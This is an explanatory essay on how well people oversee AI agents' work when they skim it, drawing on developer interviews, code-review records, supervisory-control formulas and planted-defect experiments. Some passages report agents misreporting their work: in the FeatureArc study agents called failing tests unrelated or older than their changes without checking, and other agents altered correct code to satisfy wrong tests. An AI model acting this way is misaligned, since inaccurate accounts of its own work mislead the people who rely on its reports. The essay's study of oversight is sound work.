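# How well people review the work of AI agents when they only skim it

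## What does it mean to be the boss of AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task of several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, with little human input. Software companies now market agents to office workers as well as programmers. A worker who uses an agent gives it a task, leaves it to work, and then decides whether the result is good enough to use.

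Suppose an analyst in a purchasing department has to find out which suppliers raised their prices over the past year. She points an agent at a folder of 400 invoices, describes the comparison she wants and goes to a meeting. The agent opens the files, copies the prices into a spreadsheet, calculates the changes and writes half a page on the result. When she comes back, she can forward the work to her manager, ask for changes, or check it against the invoices. Opening all 400 could take her nearly as long as doing the job herself. *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to the office agent Anthropic sells, outlines the same way of working, in which the user describes an outcome, steps away and comes back to finished work.

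The spreadsheet is the agent's output. The half page is a summary of what the agent did and found, which the agent usually writes itself. Most agents also show a trace, which is a record of their plan, actions and reasons. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork*, the trace in that product covers the files the agent opens, the tools it uses and the choices it makes. Coding agents add test results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), when the company launched its coding agent in May 2025, a task took between 1 and 30 minutes, and the user then got changed files, a summary, logs and test results. The user could ask for revisions, take the changes over directly or open a pull request, which is a proposed code change that goes to review before it is added to the program. OpenAI added that users still had to review all of the agent's code by hand.

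The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept the work. Skimming means accepting work based on a summary, a sample or surface signs such as a passed test. The analyst is skimming if she reads the half page, opens two or three invoices and forwards the result.

With a chatbot, she would have pasted in an invoice, asked about it and read the answer before moving on to the next, so she would have seen every step. An agent works out of her sight, and it sometimes changes things, for example by editing a file or filling in a web form. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that users of agents therefore have to assess actions as well as outputs.

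### Where the term comes from

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), a study of office work, introduced the term "agent boss" for a person who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them. Microsoft expected every employee to become one, in three overlapping phases. First, AI acts as an assistant. Next, agents join teams and take on particular tasks at human direction. Finally, agents run entire business processes while people set the direction, "checking in as needed", though Microsoft didn't specify how much checking that would involve.

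Microsoft also proposed that companies manage the human-agent ratio, which covers how many agents a role or task needs and how many people it takes to guide them. Having too few agents per person wastes capacity, but Microsoft warned that having too many overwhelms people's capacity for judgement, which brings business risk and possibly burnout. It called the right ratio task-specific and gave no general limit. In a separate guide to the role, Microsoft suggests, without citing measurements, that one person can manage dozens of agents on repetitive, rules-based tasks. It suggests more oversight for agents that act in other business applications. The guide also advises the boss to focus on outcomes and stay open to unexpected paths, which is reasonable advice only when a bad outcome is easy to recognise.

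For the 2025 report, a research firm surveyed 31,000 knowledge workers (people who typically work at a desk) in 31 countries in February and March of that year. The results mostly show what people expected and how they felt about AI. In the survey, 36% of leaders and 21% of employees thought managing agents could become part of their own or their team's work within five years. Microsoft also scored respondents on seven signs of an "agent boss mindset". These included regular use of AI, time saved and trust in AI for important work, but none concerned checking what an agent had done.

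Microsoft sells agents, and its post launching the report, *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), also announced new agents and a store for finding more. Tech Brew's *Microsoft’s future of work report* also remarked on the timing. Alexia Cambon, a senior director of research at Microsoft, told Tech Brew's reporter that agents need close human supervision. Cambon's remark deserves some weight because a seller has more to gain from describing the supervision as light, although Cambon also presented this supervision as a source of new jobs.

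Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) no longer uses "agent boss" or "human-agent ratio", but it keeps the same division of labour, with agents executing the work and people directing it and owning the outcome. Review gets more attention than it did a year earlier. Half of the respondents named quality control of AI output as a skill that matters more as AI takes on more work, and 86% said they treat AI output as a starting point rather than a final answer. The 20,000 respondents, from ten countries, all used AI at work already, and they were describing themselves, so the 86% measures intentions. Microsoft observed that approving one bad output is manageable but that the risk compounds when many get through. The number of active agents in its own office software had grown fifteenfold in a year. As with the previous edition, the findings were tied to products, and Microsoft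 (2026) used them to present its Copilot assistant and Agent 365, a system for keeping agents under control.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

To find out what people in this position do, Dhanorkar and her co-authors, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They published the results in June 2026. Twelve participants used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, because developers at other firms were reluctant to talk about confidential projects. On production software, the participants usually gave agents small jobs that ran for a minute or less. These conditions were favourable because skilled people with good tools were checking short pieces of work. Dhanorkar and her colleagues expect other groups to have more trouble, which is plausible, but interviews with developers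 cannot establish it.

The developers' accounts show how directing an agent differs from managing a person. A colleague fills the gaps in an instruction with common sense, but one developer had to specify which programming language to use. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one elsewhere hours later. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so a third developer would stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. One participant estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time but still sounded very confident, so its tone didn't help in spotting errors. Even after a successful correction, the developer had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other things along the way.

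The study groups supervision into four forms by when it takes place. Before handing over a task, some developers set limits. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions and considered it the most important asset. Others kept the default settings. Next, developers planned with the agent. They had it draft a plan, questioned the plan, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They put effort into planning partly so that they would have less to review and repair later.

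Most participants never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who opened the logs only glanced at them. Participants noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that short tasks left little to watch, so the finding may not hold for agents that work for hours. Some agents provide for live oversight through permission prompts, which are requests for a person's approval before the agent takes an action.

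The developers talked about reviewing afterwards more than the other forms, and their standards varied with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Several found agents' code hard to review because they had not written it themselves, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. The interviewers acknowledge that the sequence of four forms partly reflects their questions, which asked about the time before, during and after a task.

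The developers took shortcuts in the final review. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work. One read the plan, objected to whatever looked wrong and ignored the steps in between. This saves a lot of reading and works as long as the agent follows the plan.

Other developers took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and a failed test shows where to look. But passed tests don't prove that code is correct, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to test. A reviewer who reads only test results will never see a silent defect, which is an error that produces no warning and passes the checks provided. The risk is greater when the agent also writes the tests, because it can misread the task in the same way in both the code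 and the tests. One developer had considered this problem and wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests, so that nobody would need to read the code. Somebody would still have to review the tests well.

Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's explanations and its list of changes. One was satisfied when the changes matched the reasons the agent had given for them. This kind of check can catch work that differs from the agent's explanation, but not a mistake that appears in both.

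The last shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language that the participant had not known a month earlier, and said: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This reviewer did not skim. What was missing was domain depth, the working knowledge of a field that lets a person judge an output without help, and reading more lines would not have supplied it. (Whether people keep that knowledge once they stop doing the work is a separate worry.)

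Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They have a point, since a developer who reads everything loses much of the time saved by delegating. But the study did not count errors, so it does not show how many the shortcuts let through or whether "good enough" review was good enough. Its findings also apply only partly to other work. The purchasing analyst can skim a summary like a developer, but she has no test suite to run on her spreadsheet.

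### Errors made and errors caught

The researchers saw signs of automation bias in people's trust in agents on unfamiliar work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. By that definition, the developer with the Go feature may not have shown it, because there was no contrary evidence to ignore. The analyst would show it if she remembered a supplier's letter announcing a price rise but still accepted the "no change" in the agent's spreadsheet. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. The analyst would be complacent if she stopped opening invoices after thirty clean comparisons, and she might then never see the evidence that would have made her doubt the result.

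Two rates determine how much harm this does. The error rate is the share of an agent's outputs that contain an error that matters. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose the agent copied one price from each of the 400 invoices and got 20 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. The analyst opens 40 invoices at random and overlooks nothing in them. On average she will find 2 of the 20 errors, a detection rate of 10%, and 18 wrong prices will go to her manager. In general, with N outputs, an error rate e and a detection rate d, the number of errors that get through is

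N × e × (1 − d), here 400 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 18.

Setting limits and planning with the agent mainly affect the error rate, e, while watching and reviewing mainly affect the detection rate, d. When d is this low, improving the agent helps more than having the reviewer work somewhat harder. Halving the error rate would cut the missed errors from 18 to 9, while doubling the sample to 80 invoices would cut them only to 16. This assumes she keeps checking as before when the agent improves.

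In an ordinary office, nobody knows how many errors there were to find, so nobody can work out the detection rate. Software teams leave a record of their reviews, so researchers can count substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment on a pull request, and silent approvals, in which a person approved it without comment. These counts are a rough guide to how much checking went on, because a silent approval may follow an hour of careful reading or none at all.

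## How much agent work do people check, and how much could they?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools and later gave outside researchers access to its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses those records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

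The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none. The number of active developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which left each with about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers were active on only about one more day a month than before, so they had little extra time for this work.

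### Where the reviews went

At the start, 89% of pull requests got at least one review from a person, and by the end 68% did. The share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half of all pull requests. AI review bots went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. (Whether a bot can replace a human reviewer is a separate question.)

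Because the total more than tripled, the shares give a poor idea of the numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and they divide up roughly like this:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |

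People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on fell by almost half. The number of pull requests that no human reviewer touched changed the most, rising ninefold. These counts assume that the starting shares describe early 2025, the baseline for the 3.1-fold growth, but He and colleagues do not say so. The substantive share had peaked at about 48% of merged pull requests before the target was set. If 48% were the starting point, substantive reviews would have risen closer to 1.4-fold than 1.7-fold.

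The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. If 1.5 times as many people each comment as often as before, the total rises about 1.5-fold, close to the figure in the table. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for commenting, with the extra work getting either a silent approval or no human review. But a median can hide a lot of variation, and a few people at this company reviewed far more than the rest.

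The records give little support to the explanation that reviewers cared less about code from an AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. The labelled ones also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The comparison cannot show that AI authorship caused these differences, because the labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. But the results fit a shortage of reviewers' time better than a lack of interest in AI code.

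Some of the change also came from company policy. Late in the period, the company began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the 99 in the table never reached a person. This reduced delays, but only for the pull requests that skipped the queue for human review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

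These are all records of a second review. The review history looks the same whether the developer who ran the agent read every line before opening the pull request or read nothing. In an office, there is often no second review. The purchasing analyst with 400 invoices is the only person who checks the agent's spreadsheet before it goes to her manager. Her check corresponds to the developer's own reading, which this study could not observe.

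### Did more bad code get through?

If thinner review had let through a lot more bad code, the company should have had to undo or repair more of it. He and colleagues checked for this in two ways, first by counting reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, but pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

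They then checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written changes. In the seven days after merging an AI-written change, a developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than after merging another kind of change. But the developer was also about five points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature there. Bad code would not cause that second increase, but busy developers open more pull requests of every kind. The difference between the two effects was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 points after fourteen, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

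The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data don't support a much stronger claim. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that removing the change is the best fix. The second measure misses repairs made more than two weeks later, by a colleague, or in another repository (a separately stored collection of code). Neither measure covers service failures or code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

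Tests and customer complaints are most likely to miss silent defects. Suppose an agent writes a billing rule that rounds the wrong way on a few invoices. Every test passes and no customer complains, so nobody reverts the change, and the company's record looks the same as if the rule were correct. A reviewer who read the code might have caught the error.

However, pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests in general. Developers may have used their new speed to fix old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI introduced. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported problems. The reviews that disappeared may also have seldom caught serious errors, or the bots may have caught what people would have caught. The flat revert rate is consistent with all of these explanations.

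### Review in open-source projects

This was one firm, with generous budgets and a public target that rewarded merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. The comparison was meant to provide evidence for the paper's proposal that AI companies should have auditors test whether staff understand AI-written work.

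A merged pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks. The researchers identified AI-written code by the marks that some agents leave, such as a standard line in the description of a change. By this method, about 17% of pull requests involved AI in the second quarter of 2026. The true share is certainly higher because many tools leave no mark, so the "non-AI" group also contains some AI-written code.

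In June 2026, people had reviewed 78.8% of the non-AI pull requests and 71.2% of the AI ones. These percentages count every pull request equally, so projects with thousands of them dominate the result. In an average over projects that gives more weight to those with more core contributors, the rates were nearly equal, at 78.2% for non-AI code and 78.1% for AI code.

To see how this can happen, suppose one project has 10 contributors who merge 900 AI-written changes and review 60% of them, while another has 30 contributors who merge 100 and review 90%. Counting every change equally gives a review rate of 63%. Weighting the two projects by their contributors gives 82.5%. The 63% figure is better for estimating how much AI code nobody else has reviewed, and the 82.5% figure for estimating how a typical contributor's project treats such code. The fact that the gap vanishes suggests that a limited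 number of projects, with a lot of AI code for their size, account for most of it.

The lowest rate was for a third group, which the researchers call fleet operators. These are 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed 19.8% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, down from about half in early 2024. Over the same period, the group's share of all merged pull requests rose from under 5% to about 15%. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume and did not check how much of its work came from AI, so these figures describe review at very high volume, not review of agents' work specifically.

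When we add up the monthly counts for all three groups, the share of merged pull requests with a human review fell from about 76% in early 2024 to about 68% in June 2026. The fleet accounts explain nearly all of that fall, and the share outside them stayed at about 77%. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, the same calculation gives 76% and then 78%, so established projects kept up their reviewing. The fall came from projects that joined the sample later or were active less regularly.

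Comments became sparser almost everywhere. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on non-AI code and 1.4 on AI code, counting only pull requests that a person had reviewed. Much of this drop is because changes got longer. For non-AI code, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the average number of comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Comments on this code fell by about a quarter per pull request but by more than half per line. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few reviewers would comment on, so the per-line drop probably overstates how much attention fell.

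Comments did not keep up with the volume of code at the company or in established open-source projects, but in the open-source projects a person still reviewed nearly four in five changes. Unlike the company, these projects had no executive asking for twice as many merges, and maintainers who accept code from strangers have good reason to look at it first. Neither study tested whether these factors explain the difference.

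### What office workers report

No comparable log exists for spreadsheets, contracts or market reports. The closest evidence is *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States, and a quarter each were in the United Kingdom and Australia. The survey, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026, became known for the word "botsitting". This means the work of making AI usable by giving it background information, checking its output and fixing its mistakes.

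The Work AI Institute ran the survey. Glean's *Where research and evidence meet real work* shows that the institute belongs to Glean, which sells an AI platform to businesses. The survey is therefore Glean's own research, although several of its authors work at universities. Its main diagnosis, that workplace AI lacks information about the company using it, suits Glean's commercial interests.

According to the survey, workers spend 6.4 hours a week on botsitting, but only 2.2 of those hours go on supervising outputs. Supplying background information takes 2.3 hours, debugging takes 1.7, and jobs such as cleaning up and moving between tools take 0.2. The same workers said that automation saved them about 11 hours a week, which is 12 minutes of supervising for each hour saved if both estimates are right. People are not good at recalling how they divided up a week, and the questions covered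 chatbots as well as agents.

The survey is also the source of a claim that 69% of AI users pass on AI work they haven't checked, don't fully understand or couldn't defend. That figure is too broad to be much use here because it includes people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes. More relevantly, 41% of the workers surveyed said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain if asked, and 12% said they had knowingly delivered output they believed was wrong. People tend to under-report conduct that reflects badly on them, so the true figures may be higher.

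Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. Careful checking may have improved the results, or people who get more out of AI may use it for work that is worth checking.

### A company with more agent hours than staff hours

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. It estimates that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. This is the time that full reading would take, not the time employees actually spend on it.

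Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing and by monitoring whole chains of agents at once. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work" and describe human attention as the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, came from agents waiting for human input. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which leaves less time to review agents' work carefully.

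Anthropic has also measured how far Claude has taken over its research and development. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. More than 90% of the work involved at least some collaboration with AI. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do everything in this definition without understanding the result. The definition does allow this, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how often it happens.

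Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents as a separate measurement. This makes sense because the share of work that AI leads measures how much there is to supervise, not how well people supervise it. Statements from inside the industry suggest that close reading is becoming less common. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, has published a scale of AI adoption and placed the company on the third step, where people manage by exception, stepping in only when something needs them. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Both remarks come from individuals at companies that build the agents, where people probably rely on them more than almost anyone else does.

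### How many agents can one person supervise?

Engineers who work on robots met this problem more than twenty years ago, when they wanted one operator to run several machines. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that a person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can work usefully without attention and how much attention it then needs before it can carry on. In its common form, with agents in place of robots, the formula is

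agents per person = unattended time / attention time + 1.

Suppose the purchasing analyst's agents each work for 40 minutes on their own, and she then takes 20 minutes to review a result and assign the next task. While one agent is working, she has time to deal with two others, so she can manage 40/20 + 1 = 3 agents. If she skims each result in 5 minutes, she has time for eight others and can manage 40/5 + 1 = 9 agents.

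With 20-minute reviews, she can check three results an hour, however many agents she has. A fourth agent would only have to wait for her. If the agents could work alone for 80 minutes, then by the formula she could run five of them, but she would still review three results an hour. To check more work, she has to spend less time on each result.

Microsoft suggests that one person can manage dozens of agents on repetitive tasks. If a person managed 24 agents and spent 20 minutes reviewing each result, every agent would have to work alone for 7 hours and 40 minutes while the person reviewed the other 23. With a 5-minute skim, that time would fall to 1 hour and 55 minutes. One person can therefore manage dozens of agents if the tasks are very long or the checks are very short.

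Working backwards from Anthropic's ratio, the formula also gives the time available to review each run. If a run takes 40 minutes, six agent hours for each staff hour would be nine runs, so a person who did nothing but review would have 6 minutes and 40 seconds for each one. The 40 minutes is an assumption, and some runs may not need their own review, but the calculation shows why most staff there can't read everything.

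### Where the formula fails

The calculation assumes that each agent finishes just as the analyst becomes free, that she notices at once, and that she remembers exactly what she asked it to do. Studies of people operating several machines found that none of these assumptions reliably holds.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people controlling several simulated drones. They took a formula that predicts how many drones one person can control and added the time each drone spends waiting for its operator. A drone may wait because the operator is working out what it was doing, is dealing with another drone first, or has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, and failing to notice was the main cause. The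 prediction fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only handled exceptions.

Cuts of that size would reduce the analyst's nine agents to three or about six. The percentages come from drones, so they are only a guide to how large the effect might be. A late response can also make a drone's mission fail, whereas a finished spreadsheet can usually wait. Software can solve only part of the problem, because she can learn from a notification that an agent has finished but still has to recall which suppliers it was comparing and why.

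The time needed to get back into a task reduces the number of agents more for a skimmer than for a careful reviewer. Suppose the analyst needs 5 minutes to remember what each agent was doing before she can start. Her careful review now takes 25 minutes, so the formula gives 2.6 agents instead of 3. Her skim takes 10 minutes, so the formula gives 5 instead of 9. She could save those 5 minutes by skipping this step, but then she would be judging the result without knowing what she had asked for.

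Under the formula, the operator is also busy every minute. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16, they performed markedly worse and were less aware of what was going on. The researchers suggested that performance drops once people are busy for more than about 70% of the time. At that limit, the analyst could supervise two agents if she reviewed their work carefully, or six if she skimmed it. Her limit may well be higher because she isn't under the same time pressure, but she also has meetings and other work.

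Another difficulty is that the formula treats agents as independent. That assumption fits three agents working on unrelated comparisons, but if they work on parts of the same report, one may use last year's exchange rates and another this year's. Somebody then has to compare their results with each other as well as check each one. The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of agents, from 3 pairs with 3 agents to 36 with 9. The developer in Dhanorkar's study had this problem with a single agent, which had made conflicting decisions in two parts of a project.

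The most serious omission is that attention time appears in the formula only as a cost. A shorter review always looks better, whatever it misses. Suppose 5% of results contain an error that matters, a 20-minute review catches 80% of those errors and a 5-minute skim catches 20%. In an eight-hour day, the analyst reviews 24 results carefully or skims 96. The number of errors that get through is

24 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.24 with careful review, and

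96 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 3.84 with skimming.

She gets four times as much work done but lets through sixteen times as many errors, nearly four a day instead of about one every four days. These detection rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the skim also caught 80% of errors, the number she missed would rise only fourfold, in proportion to the work done, and skimming might be a good choice.

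## Which errors survive a quick look?

Researchers can measure a detection rate if they plant the errors themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people aged 19 to 35 who could program in Python. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect in two others. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks that the researchers provided, and a comment pointed out the problem.

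Participants could read the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass the provided checks before they could hand in a task, but according to their instructions, these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 when they handed it in. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure.

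Asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked would have worked better. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher on the one they fixed. But these ratings were only useful for comparing one person's checks with each other, because some people rate themselves as thorough whatever they do.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect and testing the repair, so five more minutes on the other tasks would not necessarily have led participants to catch the defects they missed.

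The overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to any other set of errors, because the six planted defects varied so much in difficulty:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Listed people under only one class, even if they had attended several | 3 of 12 |
| Show the current status of each machine | Used the first reading in the file instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 |
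| Put waiting-list requests in order, without duplicates | Kept a person's first request in the file instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Treated them as different again in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

Average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.5 on each of these tasks. It was 4.1 on the class times task, where only one participant fixed the defect.

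### How a wrong program passes its checks

The billing task, the last in the table, shows how this happens. The program had to calculate each member's total from a list of charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it.

Suppose a member has approved charges of $40 and $25 and a cancelled charge of $15. The defective program gives the correct total, $65. A participant who carefully tested cancellations would therefore have seen the right answer and learned nothing about refunds. None of the provided checks can have depended on subtracting a refund either, because the code passed them all.

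When a $25 refund is added, the correct total is $40, but the program still gives $65. The simplest test that exposes the defect is one approved charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Participants could also find the defect by reading the code. Most participants found it, perhaps because everyone knows what a refund should do.

The defect in the class times was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". It changes the result only when one class ends exactly when the next begins in the same room. Testing won't reveal the error unless the reviewer thinks of that case.

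### Where the checking went wrong

Most of the defects that survived did so despite extra checking. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did more than run the provided checks in 65 of the 71 cases, yet 43 defects still got through. In 6 of those 43, the participant relied on the provided checks alone. In 23, the extra checking was too general to find the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 5, the participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one. In another 5, the participant produced output that showed the defect but didn't recognise it. In the last 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Counting those 4 as detected raises the detection rate from 39% to 45%.

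After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They did extra checks just as often as before, in about 92% of cases, but recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. So they seem to have improved by choosing better things to test. They had also had some practice by then, and they had reason to expect a trap, which people doing ordinary work usually don't have.

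Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects (2 of 12), intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (8 of 14). There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate one.

A visible failure may have briefly sharpened people's attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. The difference appeared only when the researchers subdivided the cases that followed a failure. They call it suggestive, which seems right.

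These were short tasks with artificial defects and nothing at stake, and at least one participant admitted trying less hard because of this. But confidence was just as poor a guide to accuracy in a larger experiment. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately about 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

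### Why the easy errors are already gone

The researchers chose which defects to plant in the experiment, whereas in real work the agent's own checking influences which defects reach the reviewer. A coding agent typically runs tests, fixes whatever fails and tries again until the tests pass. By the time a person looks at the result, the remaining errors are mostly ones that those tests cannot detect.

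Suppose the agent's first draft of the spreadsheet for the purchasing analyst's 400 invoices has 50 wrong prices. Thirty of them leave a visible sign, such as an empty cell or a total that doesn't add up, and the agent corrects those before it finishes. Because of this selection effect, the 20 wrong prices that reach the analyst all look like ordinary prices, and a quick look is unlikely to catch them.

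If she had received the first draft, a glance at the empty cells and odd totals would have caught 30 of its 50 errors, or 60%. The same glance at the finished spreadsheet catches none of the remaining 20, because the agent has already done that check and fixed what it found. This saves her some work, but 20 wrong prices go to her manager either way.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 tasks that involved building a software feature and then extending it in stages. The agents could write and run their own tests but never saw the hidden tests that decided whether the new code worked. In 74% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing, and in those stages the code passed the hidden tests 53% of the time. When the agent finished with a failing test, the code still passed the hidden tests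 45% of the time. Somebody who accepted work because the agent's tests had passed would have done only slightly better than somebody who ignored those tests.

When a test was still failing when the agent finished, the agent called the failure unrelated to its changes or older than them in 87.5% of cases. It had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 7% of those cases.

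Other programmers would have noticed some of the failures in this study as soon as they tried to use the agent's code. In 18% of the stages that failed the hidden tests for new behaviour, those tests could not compile with the code, most often because names were missing or mismatched.

Some errors survive a quick look partly because an agent's tests can share the mistakes in its code. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that write tests to guide their programming, most of the failed programs passed the agent's tests but not the project's own. When code and test disagree, the agent can change either one, and sometimes it changes correct code to satisfy a wrong test. It stops when the two agree, even if the code doesn't do what the user wanted.

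Running the agent again may not help either. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt each of 50 bug repairs five times. GPT-5, a model from 2025, submitted a repair every time, and 44% of its repairs passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its repairs were wrong, so five finished runs in a row did not prove that a bug was fixed. Mehta concludes that the agents kept repeating the same misreading, because wrong repairs of one bug were far more alike than repairs of different bugs. That is weak evidence, since any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change the same code.

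The selection effect is probably weaker in office work, where agents have fewer automatic checks to pass, so more work with obvious errors may reach the analyst. She would catch those errors at a glance and might then conclude that a quick look is enough.

### Training on human approval

Selection can also happen earlier, during a model's training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. If people overlook a certain kind of error, this training does little to remove it and may encourage it.

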